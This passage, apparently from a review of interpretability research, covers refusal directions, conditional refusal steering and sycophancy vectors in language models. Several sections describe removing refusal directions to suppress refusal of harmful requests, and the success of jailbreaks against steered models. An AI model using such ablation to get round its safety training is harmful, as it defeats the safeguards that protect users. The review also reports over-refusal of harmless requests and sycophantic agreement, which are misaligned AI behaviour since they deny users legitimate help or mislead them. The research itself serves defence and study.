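The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and measuring how well each one controlled refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, though this decline was smaller in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. A plausible reason is that larger models have more room for separate directions, since an activation holds 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

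A vector that partly overlaps with a known refusal direction could work simply because of the overlap. Requiring the basis vectors to be perpendicular rules this out, but later layers can still convert one into another. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore introduced a stricter requirement, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are independent in this sense if removing one doesn't change how strongly the other is present in the activation $x^{(l)}$ at any layer $l$:

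$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } u}, v\big)$$

They penalised departures from these equations during training, and so found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each controlled refusal much better than a random vector did, although those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one.

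Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions towards example refusals and answers that they had generated by steering with the difference-in-means vector. They were therefore looking for other ways to produce the replies that Arditi and colleagues' method already produces, and they acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

A search through thousands of dimensions can also find directions that change a model's behaviour but that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The researchers addressed this for one of the independent directions by showing that changes to a prompt's text could weaken it. This shows that the input can affect that direction, but not how much the model relies on it for everyday requests.

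### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Models refuse most of the harmful requests in a dataset like Arditi and colleagues', so a vector computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

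They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. At each position, they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to:

| Mismatched request | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
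|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those a few tokens later group by whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the template tokens, usually the last one, so those vectors probably reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

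Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular. Yet adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

To distinguish them, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. This makes agreement the appropriate response to a harmful request. The worked examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show the effects of steering:

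| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as expected if it carries the model's assessment of harm. But adding the refusal direction to the request about a bomb produced "No", the opposite of what more perceived harm should produce.

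This is good evidence that the directions differ, but less clear evidence about what the refusal direction does. "No" answers the question but also resembles a refusal. Adding the refusal direction might slightly raise the model's assessment of harm, but push it towards "No" strongly enough to hide any rise. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the related objection that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by prompting words associated with refusal. They added that when a steered model isn't restricted to the two fixed answers, it sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

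The harmfulness representation also contains information that a model's replies don't reveal. Some harmful requests get past a model's refusal training because they contain persuasive arguments. A classifier built on Qwen 2's harmfulness clusters correctly identified 75 per cent of such requests, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Later work has tried to use this information, and *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly.

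### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and no model can translate a sentence that the user forgot to include. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a difference in means for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B:

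| Reason for declining | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | Harmful requests in general; safety concerns; hate speech; help with crime; inappropriate topics; professional advice |
| Limits of the model | Unsupported tasks; questions that treat the model as human |
| Too little information | Incomplete requests; indeterminate requests |
| No good reason | Over-refusal of harmless requests |

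In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities well below 1, often between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were among the closest, at 0.92, while those for harmful requests in general and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and policy and the other for missing abilities or information.

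These differences aren't sampling noise. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from only 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, but directions computed from new samples of the same category had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other. Subject matter doesn't explain the differences well either, since every category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

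To check further for the effect of topic, they rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. In one case, they turned safety requests into requests beyond the model's abilities and rebuilt the direction. Without steering, the model refused 6 of 50 harmful requests by citing its own limits. With the rebuilt direction added, it did so for 26. Three rewrites towards safety requests produced small increases in safety refusals, and two of the six rewrites did not increase the intended kind of refusal. The reason for refusing therefore contributes to the direction, but the evidence is uneven.

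#### Similar effects when added

Joad and colleagues then steered each model with each direction. The test set had 100 requests that call for refusal and 100 benign ones. The results for four of Gemma's directions were as follows, with the percentage of requests refused in each group:

| Source of the direction | Strength 30: should refuse / benign | Strength 60: should refuse / benign | Strength 100: should refuse / benign |
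|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At the highest strength, the model refused nearly everything, whichever direction the researchers used. They conclude that the directions act like a single control, and that turning it up makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also more benign ones.

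The similarity is partly a result of measuring at such a high strength, because refusal rates can't differ once the model refuses every request. At strengths of 30 and 60 the directions differ clearly, and the safety directions cause many more refusals of benign requests. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the curves have a common shape.

Comparisons with the unsteered model are harder to interpret. The researchers chose the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half the requests in each group, but several refusal rates for benign requests at strength 30 are below half, and the paper doesn't explain why.

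Not every direction from this collection controls refusal in every model. Qwen's direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rates, which ended at 50 per cent for requests that called for refusal and 47 per cent for benign ones.

The refusal counts are fairly trustworthy. Joad and colleagues used a trained classifier that agreed with the human consensus on 96.3 per cent of a set of difficult replies. Arditi and colleagues looked for stock phrases, a method that agreed with the consensus on 90 per cent.

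#### Different reasons in the reply

The refusal rates converged, but the wording of the refusals still depended on the direction used. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied "I can't understand what you're saying" with the direction from incomplete requests. With the direction from questions that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing.

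An LLM judge sorted 25 replies for each direction by the reason they gave. With the direction from questions that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's nature or abilities. With the direction from incomplete requests, 76 per cent treated the request as unclear. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama, where the direction from questions that treat the model as human produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

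*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar division when comparing refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety. Adding the direction for either type generally increased refusal on requests that the model would otherwise accept, though the size of the increase varied considerably between model families. The part of each direction specific to its type changed the reason the model gave, which was missing knowledge for one and harm for the other. The evidence on reasons is an illustration with matched requests, which supports the pattern but doesn't show how often it holds.

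To find out why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on accepted benign ones.

In three layers of Gemma, the lists of the top 1,000 features for each of the 11 categories contained only about 1,200 different features, and nearly 900 of them appeared in every list. The researchers interpret the shared features as a common core, with a smaller set accounting for differences in topic and style. Lists this long could overlap for other reasons, for instance if few features are active at that position. Stronger evidence is that steering with only ten features per category also raised refusal of harmful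 and benign requests together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

#### Different effects when removed

The directions' effects differed more when they were removed than when they were added. In Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions at high strength made the model refuse almost everything, but removing any one stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals. In Qwen, removing a single direction stopped between about 1 per cent and well over half of refusals, depending on the direction. Many of these directions can therefore cause refusal without being necessary for it.

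When Joad and colleagues also removed a general safety direction, refusals on safety grounds almost disappeared, but Gemma still declined 34 to 45 per cent of the requests it had previously declined for lack of ability or information. Removing a direction computed from all the categories together suppressed refusal more broadly, which supports the idea of a shared component. Most of the individual directions captured that component too poorly for their removal to have much effect.

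### How many dimensions control requires

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examines how few directions are enough to control refusal, rather than how many exist. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions a researcher needs to reliably induce and suppress it. With two dimensions, for example, the researcher can add any combination of two vectors to an activation, or remove the part of the activation that lies in the plane they span.

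The definition requires two properties. Let $S(k)$ be the share of replies in which steering with $k$ dimensions has the intended effect and the text stays coherent. If $t$ is the steering dimensionality, then:

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } 1 \le k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

The first property is that control doesn't get worse as the number of dimensions increases to $t$. The second is that dimensions beyond $t$ improve control little or not at all. Both must hold for addition and for removal. For example, hypothetical scores of 40, 70, 90 and 91 per cent with one, two, three and five dimensions would suggest a dimensionality of three, while scores of 90, 91, 90 and 91 per cent would suggest one.

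A flat line isn't enough, because scores of 10 per cent at every size would also be flat. The behaviour also has to be under reliable control, but the definition doesn't set a minimum score for that.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They distinguished refusals triggered by a harmful request from refusals ordered by an instruction. For example, a model that would normally explain nuclear fission refuses when its prompt includes an instruction to refuse everything.

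For safety refusals, the researchers compared 200 harmful requests with 200 harmless ones, much as Arditi and colleagues had. For instructed refusals, they took harmless requests and compared activations after a refusing reply with activations after a helpful one. They extracted one, two, three and five dimensions from each set of differences. They tested adding these dimensions on 50 harmless requests and removing them on four sets of 50 requests, including harmful requests with no added instruction and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

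In both models, adding a single direction had close to the maximum effect on safety refusals, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Using more dimensions made little difference.

The result also held for directions found in different ways. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, and all but principal component analysis worked in Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference before looking for patterns. That average is the difference in means, the vector that Arditi and colleagues used, so the method discards that vector at the start. Its success in Qwen is therefore further evidence that a model can have more than one direction capable of controlling refusal.

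Five dimensions were not enough for instructed refusals. In Llama, adding dimensions found by one extraction method reached its full effect at about three, but removal was ineffective on all four sets of requests. In Qwen, removal changed whether the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the dimensions found for safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals in either model.

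Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a much richer geometry. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish that some larger number of dimensions would succeed. The researchers also obtained the two sets of vectors differently, taking the safety vectors from requests alone and the instructed-refusal vectors from text that already contained a refusal or an answer.

An activation recorded at the end of a written refusal may represent the content of the text but not what leads the model to refuse. The CAA refusal vector had a similar weakness. It came from answers that were already supplied, and it failed to increase refusal in written replies. Repeating the test with activations recorded before the reply, with and without the instruction to refuse, would help show how much of the result is due to the method and how much to the complexity of the behaviour.

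### Whether the findings conflict

An invented model with only two numbers in each activation shows how one direction can be enough when several exist. Suppose the model computes a score from an activation $(a, b)$ and refuses whenever the score is at least 4:

$$s = 3a + 2b$$

| Request and change | Activation | Score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 1) | 5 | Yes |
| Harmful, with $a$ removed | (0, 1) | 2 | No |
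| Harmful, with $b$ removed | (1, 0) | 3 | No |
| Harmless request | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmless, with 2 added to $a$ | (2, 0) | 6 | Yes |
| Harmless, with 2 added to $b$ | (0, 2) | 4 | Yes |

Each coordinate alone passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, so the steering dimensionality is one. But the coordinates are perpendicular, and adding enough of any mixture of them also causes refusal, so there is also a two-dimensional cone. Because everything feeds into one score, adding either coordinate has the same effect on whether the model refuses, as in Joad and colleagues' steering experiments.

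The example can also reproduce the puzzling removal results in Gemma. A harmful request at (0.2, 2) has a score of 4.6, almost all of it from $b$. Removing $a$ lowers the score only to 4, so the model still refuses. Adding $a$ to a harmless request would still cause refusal, so a direction can cause a behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it for a particular request.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several independent directions together has a stronger effect than removing one, and they take this as evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. The invented model shows the same effect with only one final score. A request at (2, 2) scores 10, and the model still refuses it when either coordinate is removed, but not when both are. The researchers' result does show that several directions contribute to refusal. Finding out whether these directions lead to separate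 decisions or a common one requires tracing the parts of the model that respond to each.

The later experiments rule out the claim that only one direction controls refusal, or that this direction contains everything the model represents about refusing. Zhao and colleagues' separate harmfulness direction is especially hard to reconcile with that claim. It can also induce refusal, but it changes the model's answer to a question about harm, which the refusal direction doesn't do in the same way.

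Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across types of risk, while Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different categories. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the range of requests each group studied. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics and safety concerns have similarities of 0.81 to 0.92 with each other. Joad and colleagues found the largest differences between safety refusals and refusals due to missing abilities or information. Zhao and colleagues didn't set out to study the second kind.

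Refusal without any safety reason is the harder case. Joad and colleagues found that much of it survived the removal of a safety direction, and Wang and colleagues found the same for instructed refusals. These refusals could still reach a common final score by another route, as a request with a large $b$ does when $a$ is removed, or they could depend on a different mechanism. There is strong evidence that one direction controls refusals of harmful requests, but it doesn't extend to every case in which a model declines to help.

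## Making a model refuse only harmful requests

Adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), adding one to Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight chat model, raised the refusal rate from 19 to 98 per cent for harmful requests and from 1 to 92 per cent for harmless ones. A Qwen model steered in the same way refused to name two countries that use the euro.

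A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so researchers also test whether models answer harmless ones. The harmful requests often include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal training. XSTest is a common test of over-refusal, with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Researchers need to check accuracy on maths or general knowledge separately, because a steered model can answer incorrectly without refusing.

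### Checking the prompt first

Lee and colleagues' solution, conditional activation steering (CAST), checks the prompt before applying the refusal vector $v$. The check uses a second vector, the condition vector $c$. To find it, they recorded activations for 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories and 4,050 everyday instructions, and took the line along which these activations varied most. The check measures how closely the prompt's activation $h$ lines up with $c$, and adds the refusal vector only if the result $s$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

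$$s = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}, \qquad h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(In practice, the method also applies a smoothing function to the projection.) Suppose $c$ is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has $s = 3/5 = 0.6$ and triggers steering, while (5, 12) has $s = 5/13 \approx 0.38$ and doesn't. If the prompt triggers steering, the method adds the refusal vector to the model's activations for every token of its reply.

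A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether values above or below the threshold trigger steering. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST for comparison, searches only the first 15 layers, where the original experiments had found the most reliable signals. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and triggered steering when $s$ was *below* 0.048. The condition vector therefore separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful prompts aren't necessarily more similar to it.

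Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage refused, with harmful requests first:

| Model | No steering | Vector always added | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
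| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

CAST prevented nearly all the extra refusals of harmless requests. But in six of the seven models, it lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with keeping the vector always on.

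The same check can enforce narrower rules, such as refusing hate speech or requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, probably because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories.

However, the harmless test requests came from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that had also supplied the harmless training examples. CAST did much worse on unfamiliar material. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to three newer models, none of which solved any of the 200 maths problems they were given from two benchmarks. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models using CAST scored 3 per cent or less on the same benchmarks.

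Both groups were promoting rival methods, but Sheng and colleagues also showed the cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of CAST's threshold, so CAST applied the refusal vector. The problem barely showed on XSTest, where the same model answered 90 per cent of questions with steering and 92.4 per cent without.

### A vector that shrinks to zero on harmless requests

AlphaSteer multiplies each activation by a matrix to compute the vector to add. Sheng and colleagues construct the matrix so that this vector is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The method therefore needs no separate check to turn steering on or off.

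The method depends on finding directions that harmless activations barely use. Here is an invented example in two dimensions. Suppose all harmless activations have a second coordinate of zero, while a typical harmful one is (2, 1). If the refusal vector is (3, 4), this matrix does the job:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Request | Activation | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
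| Harmless | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Harmless but unusual | (3, 0.5) | (1.5, 2) |

The first coordinate doesn't affect the matrix's output, so harmless activations stay unchanged, however large they are. The second coordinate is the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which they have no component. The method can still fail, as in the last row, where a harmless request's activation has a component in the null space and so receives part of the refusal vector.

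Real activations use every dimension to some extent, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60 per cent of directions that harmless activations use least as the null space. They find these directions from about 14,000 harmless prompts. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything outside them, and a second matrix $W$ turns what is left into the refusal vector:

$$h' = h + \lambda W P h, \qquad W = \arg\min_{W} \; \lVert W P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert W P \rVert^2$$

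$H_m$ holds the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, and $R$ contains one copy of the refusal vector for each prompt. The first term makes the output match the refusal vector, and the second discourages overfitting. $\lambda$ is the steering coefficient. The solution has an exact formula, and fitting it for Llama 3.1 took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning the model on the same amount of data took 20 minutes.

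The researchers disguised 100 harmful questions with seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which they had used in training. Each cell gives the percentage of these attacks that the model refused, followed by its accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions:

| Model | No steering | Vector always added | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 / 81 | 100 / 65 | 81 / 0 | 92 / 84 |
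| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 / 96 | 100 / 1 | 67 / 0 | 97 / 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 / 79 | 99 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 98 / 79 |

AlphaSteer defended against attacks almost as well as the always-on vector and preserved the models' maths ability. It also avoided over-refusal. Llama answered 91.2 per cent of the XSTest questions with AlphaSteer, compared with 4 per cent with the vector always on.

The harmless training prompts included maths problems, which might have given AlphaSteer an unfair advantage over CAST. But removing them hardly changed accuracy, with the largest drop being from 95 to 91 per cent, in Qwen. The remaining harmless prompts apparently covered most of the directions that maths problems use.

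The steering coefficient still has to be chosen carefully. On three attacks that scramble the text of a request, Llama refused at most 15 per cent of requests at a coefficient of 0.4 and at least 84 per cent at 0.5, the setting used in the main tests. Sheng and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and say they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or models trained for long reasoning.

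### Refusing, then offering an alternative

A correct refusal can still be unhelpful. Llama 3.1 often replies to harmful requests with little more than "I can't answer that". Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to add an explanation or a safe alternative to the refusal.

The method first measures how far the prompt has already moved the model towards refusing. In each of the $L$ layers, it takes the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and that layer's refusal vector, and averages the results:

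$$s_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\big(h^{(l)}, r^{(l)}\big)$$

Steering starts only if the average is above zero. Averaging makes the check less dependent on one layer, which matters because a check that used only Qwen's steering layer was positive for nearly every input.

To find a vector for alternatives, the researchers had the model refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, either in one short sentence or with a reason and a safe suggestion added. They took the difference in means and removed the part that lay along the refusal vector. During the reply, the refusal vector fades while the alternative vector grows. At token $i$ of at most $T = 512$, their coefficients are:

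$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}(0)\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}(0)\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama, the refusal coefficient falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative coefficient rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that both refused and offered an alternative or explanation from 12.9 to 79.0 per cent. The refusal rate fell slightly, from 93.5 to 92.3 per cent, so ALTSTEER changed how the model refused without making it refuse more often. Qwen 2.5 already refused with an alternative or explanation in 96 per cent of its replies, so it had little room to improve. Maths accuracy and XSTest scores stayed within two points of those of the unsteered models.

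More explanation also gave Llama more opportunities to reveal something harmful. Over four sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of replies with an alternative or explanation from 24.5 to 74.6 per cent, and the share of those replies that contained harmful information from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. Such harmful replies therefore rose from about 2 to 13 per cent of all replies. This count leaves out harmful replies that offered neither an alternative nor an explanation, so it doesn't show how total harm changed. With the alternative vector alone, the harmful share was 24.9 per cent instead of 18.0, so the early refusal vector helps to limit the problem.

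### Amplifying a refusal feature

CAST, AlphaSteer and ALTSTEER all build vectors from contrasting examples. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) instead looked for refusal among the features of a sparse autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which at most 32 are active for any one activation. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's vector by the feature's value and adding the results.

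To steer, they fix one feature at a chosen value $k$. They also restore whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so the net effect is:

$$x' = x + (k - z_i)\,d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's ordinary value and $d_i$ is its vector. If a feature has a value of 2 and the researchers fix it at 12, they add 10 times its vector. This is activation addition with a coefficient that depends on how active the feature already is.

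They found 52 candidate features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Then they fixed each at 12 and chose the one that most increased refusal of unsafe prompts. The table compares its effects with those of a system prompt about safety:

| Percentage | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
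| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) correct | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) correct | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Setting the feature to 12 more than halved maths accuracy. The system prompt protected slightly better against multi-turn attacks and barely reduced the model's abilities, though it did less to stop single unsafe prompts.

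O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, the steered model picked C far too often. Amplifying a feature related to philosophy could damage accuracy even more, so the problem isn't specific to refusal. Steering with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B similarly raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent but lowered maths accuracy from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent.

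Steering without autoencoder features can also harm a model's performance. Sheng and colleagues' always-on vector reduced Qwen's maths accuracy from 96 to 1 per cent. Gentler steering can protect against some attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues fixed two refusal features at only 4, the success rate of jailbreaks that append a computer-optimised string of text fell from 54 to 13 per cent, with no loss in maths accuracy. However, the attackers had optimised those strings against the unsteered model, and might have succeeded more often if they had optimised them against the steered one.

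### When the model misjudges a request

CAST, AlphaSteer and ALTSTEER can work only if the model's activations already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Lee and colleagues added training examples for CAST, its performance soon levelled off, and they attribute this to a limit on what the model itself represents. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request's activations look entirely harmless, like (2, 0) in the example, AlphaSteer's matrix adds nothing to them.

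Kwon and colleagues measured these errors for ALTSTEER. In Llama, the check missed 23.5 per cent of harmful requests. Harmful requests made up about 39 per cent of the test set and 95.9 per cent of the requests that triggered steering. These figures imply that about 2 per cent of harmless requests triggered it. At the same error rates, if only 1 per cent of requests were harmful, about 77 harmful and 210 harmless requests in every 10,000 would trigger steering.

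The choice of internal signal affects which requests the check misses. ALTSTEER's check looks for signs that the model is about to refuse, so it is likely to miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which most need steering. *PatchBench* (2026) trains CAST's condition vector on these requests. A check for harmfulness can miss requests too. The model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, but when Kwon and colleagues tried a harmfulness classifier based on that finding, it missed many harmful requests from datasets it hadn't been built on.

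Another option is to have a separate model judge which prompts are harmful. O'Brien and colleagues amplified their refusal feature only when a safety classifier labelled the prompt unsafe. This avoided much of the over-refusal and loss of accuracy, but refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 27.6 percentage points instead of 37.7 because the classifier missed some of them.

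## Separating sycophancy from honest agreement

A refusal vector can make a model turn down harmless requests. Similarly, a sycophancy vector that reduces every kind of agreement will make the model contradict users who are right, and a test in which all the users are wrong won't reveal this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also raises the concern that a treatment could lower a model's sycophancy score just by making it stubborn.

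Steering can separate sycophancy from honest agreement only if the model represents them differently and a vector can act on the difference. Experiments have given conflicting results, probably in part because researchers extracted their vectors in different ways.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, defined each kind of agreement by comparing the user's claim $c$, the model's answer $y$ and the correct answer $y^*$:

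| | Correct answer ($y = y^*$) | Incorrect answer ($y \neq y^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user ($y = c$) | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees ($y \neq c$) | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

They treated sycophantic praise as a separate behaviour, which can accompany any of the four. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12=5" contains both praise and sycophantic agreement.

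A model might also repeat a false claim because it doesn't have the right answer. To rule this out, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the prompt contained no opinion. The model had to answer correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts and give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one. The questions covered simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts and claims, such as which country a city is in.

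The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference in mean activations, taken at the end of each completed answer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, and middle layers distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Four other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, had the same pattern.

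Different directions don't guarantee separate control, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three of the models with each vector. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
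| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The averages include layers where steering had very little effect, so the ratio between the last two columns is more informative than the size of the changes. In every row, the target behaviour changed at least three times as much as any other. When the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from Qwen3-30B and steered again, steering still mainly changed the target behaviour.

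However, the main experiment mostly made well-behaved models worse. The filter had left only easy questions, so the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim and agreed with nearly every true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues had to add the sycophantic-agreement vector and subtract the genuine-agreement vector to see any change. This is evidence that the two behaviours can be changed separately, but not that subtracting a vector corrects a model that is already sycophantic.

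Another experiment came closer to testing whether steering can reduce sycophancy without reducing genuine agreement. It used questions from TruthfulQA in which the user suggests an answer. Without steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2 per cent agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered these figures to 45.3 and 6.0 per cent, relative falls of about 9 and 3 per cent. The effect was still selective, but small, and genuine agreement was so rare to begin with that the test could not easily have detected a loss of it.

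The praise results apply to a narrow form of flattery. The researchers measured praise during steering by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective and using a classifier to judge whether the adjective was flattering. Their follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A vector that makes the model call the user brilliant may therefore not control how much it praises a mediocre essay.

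### Facts, opinions and motives

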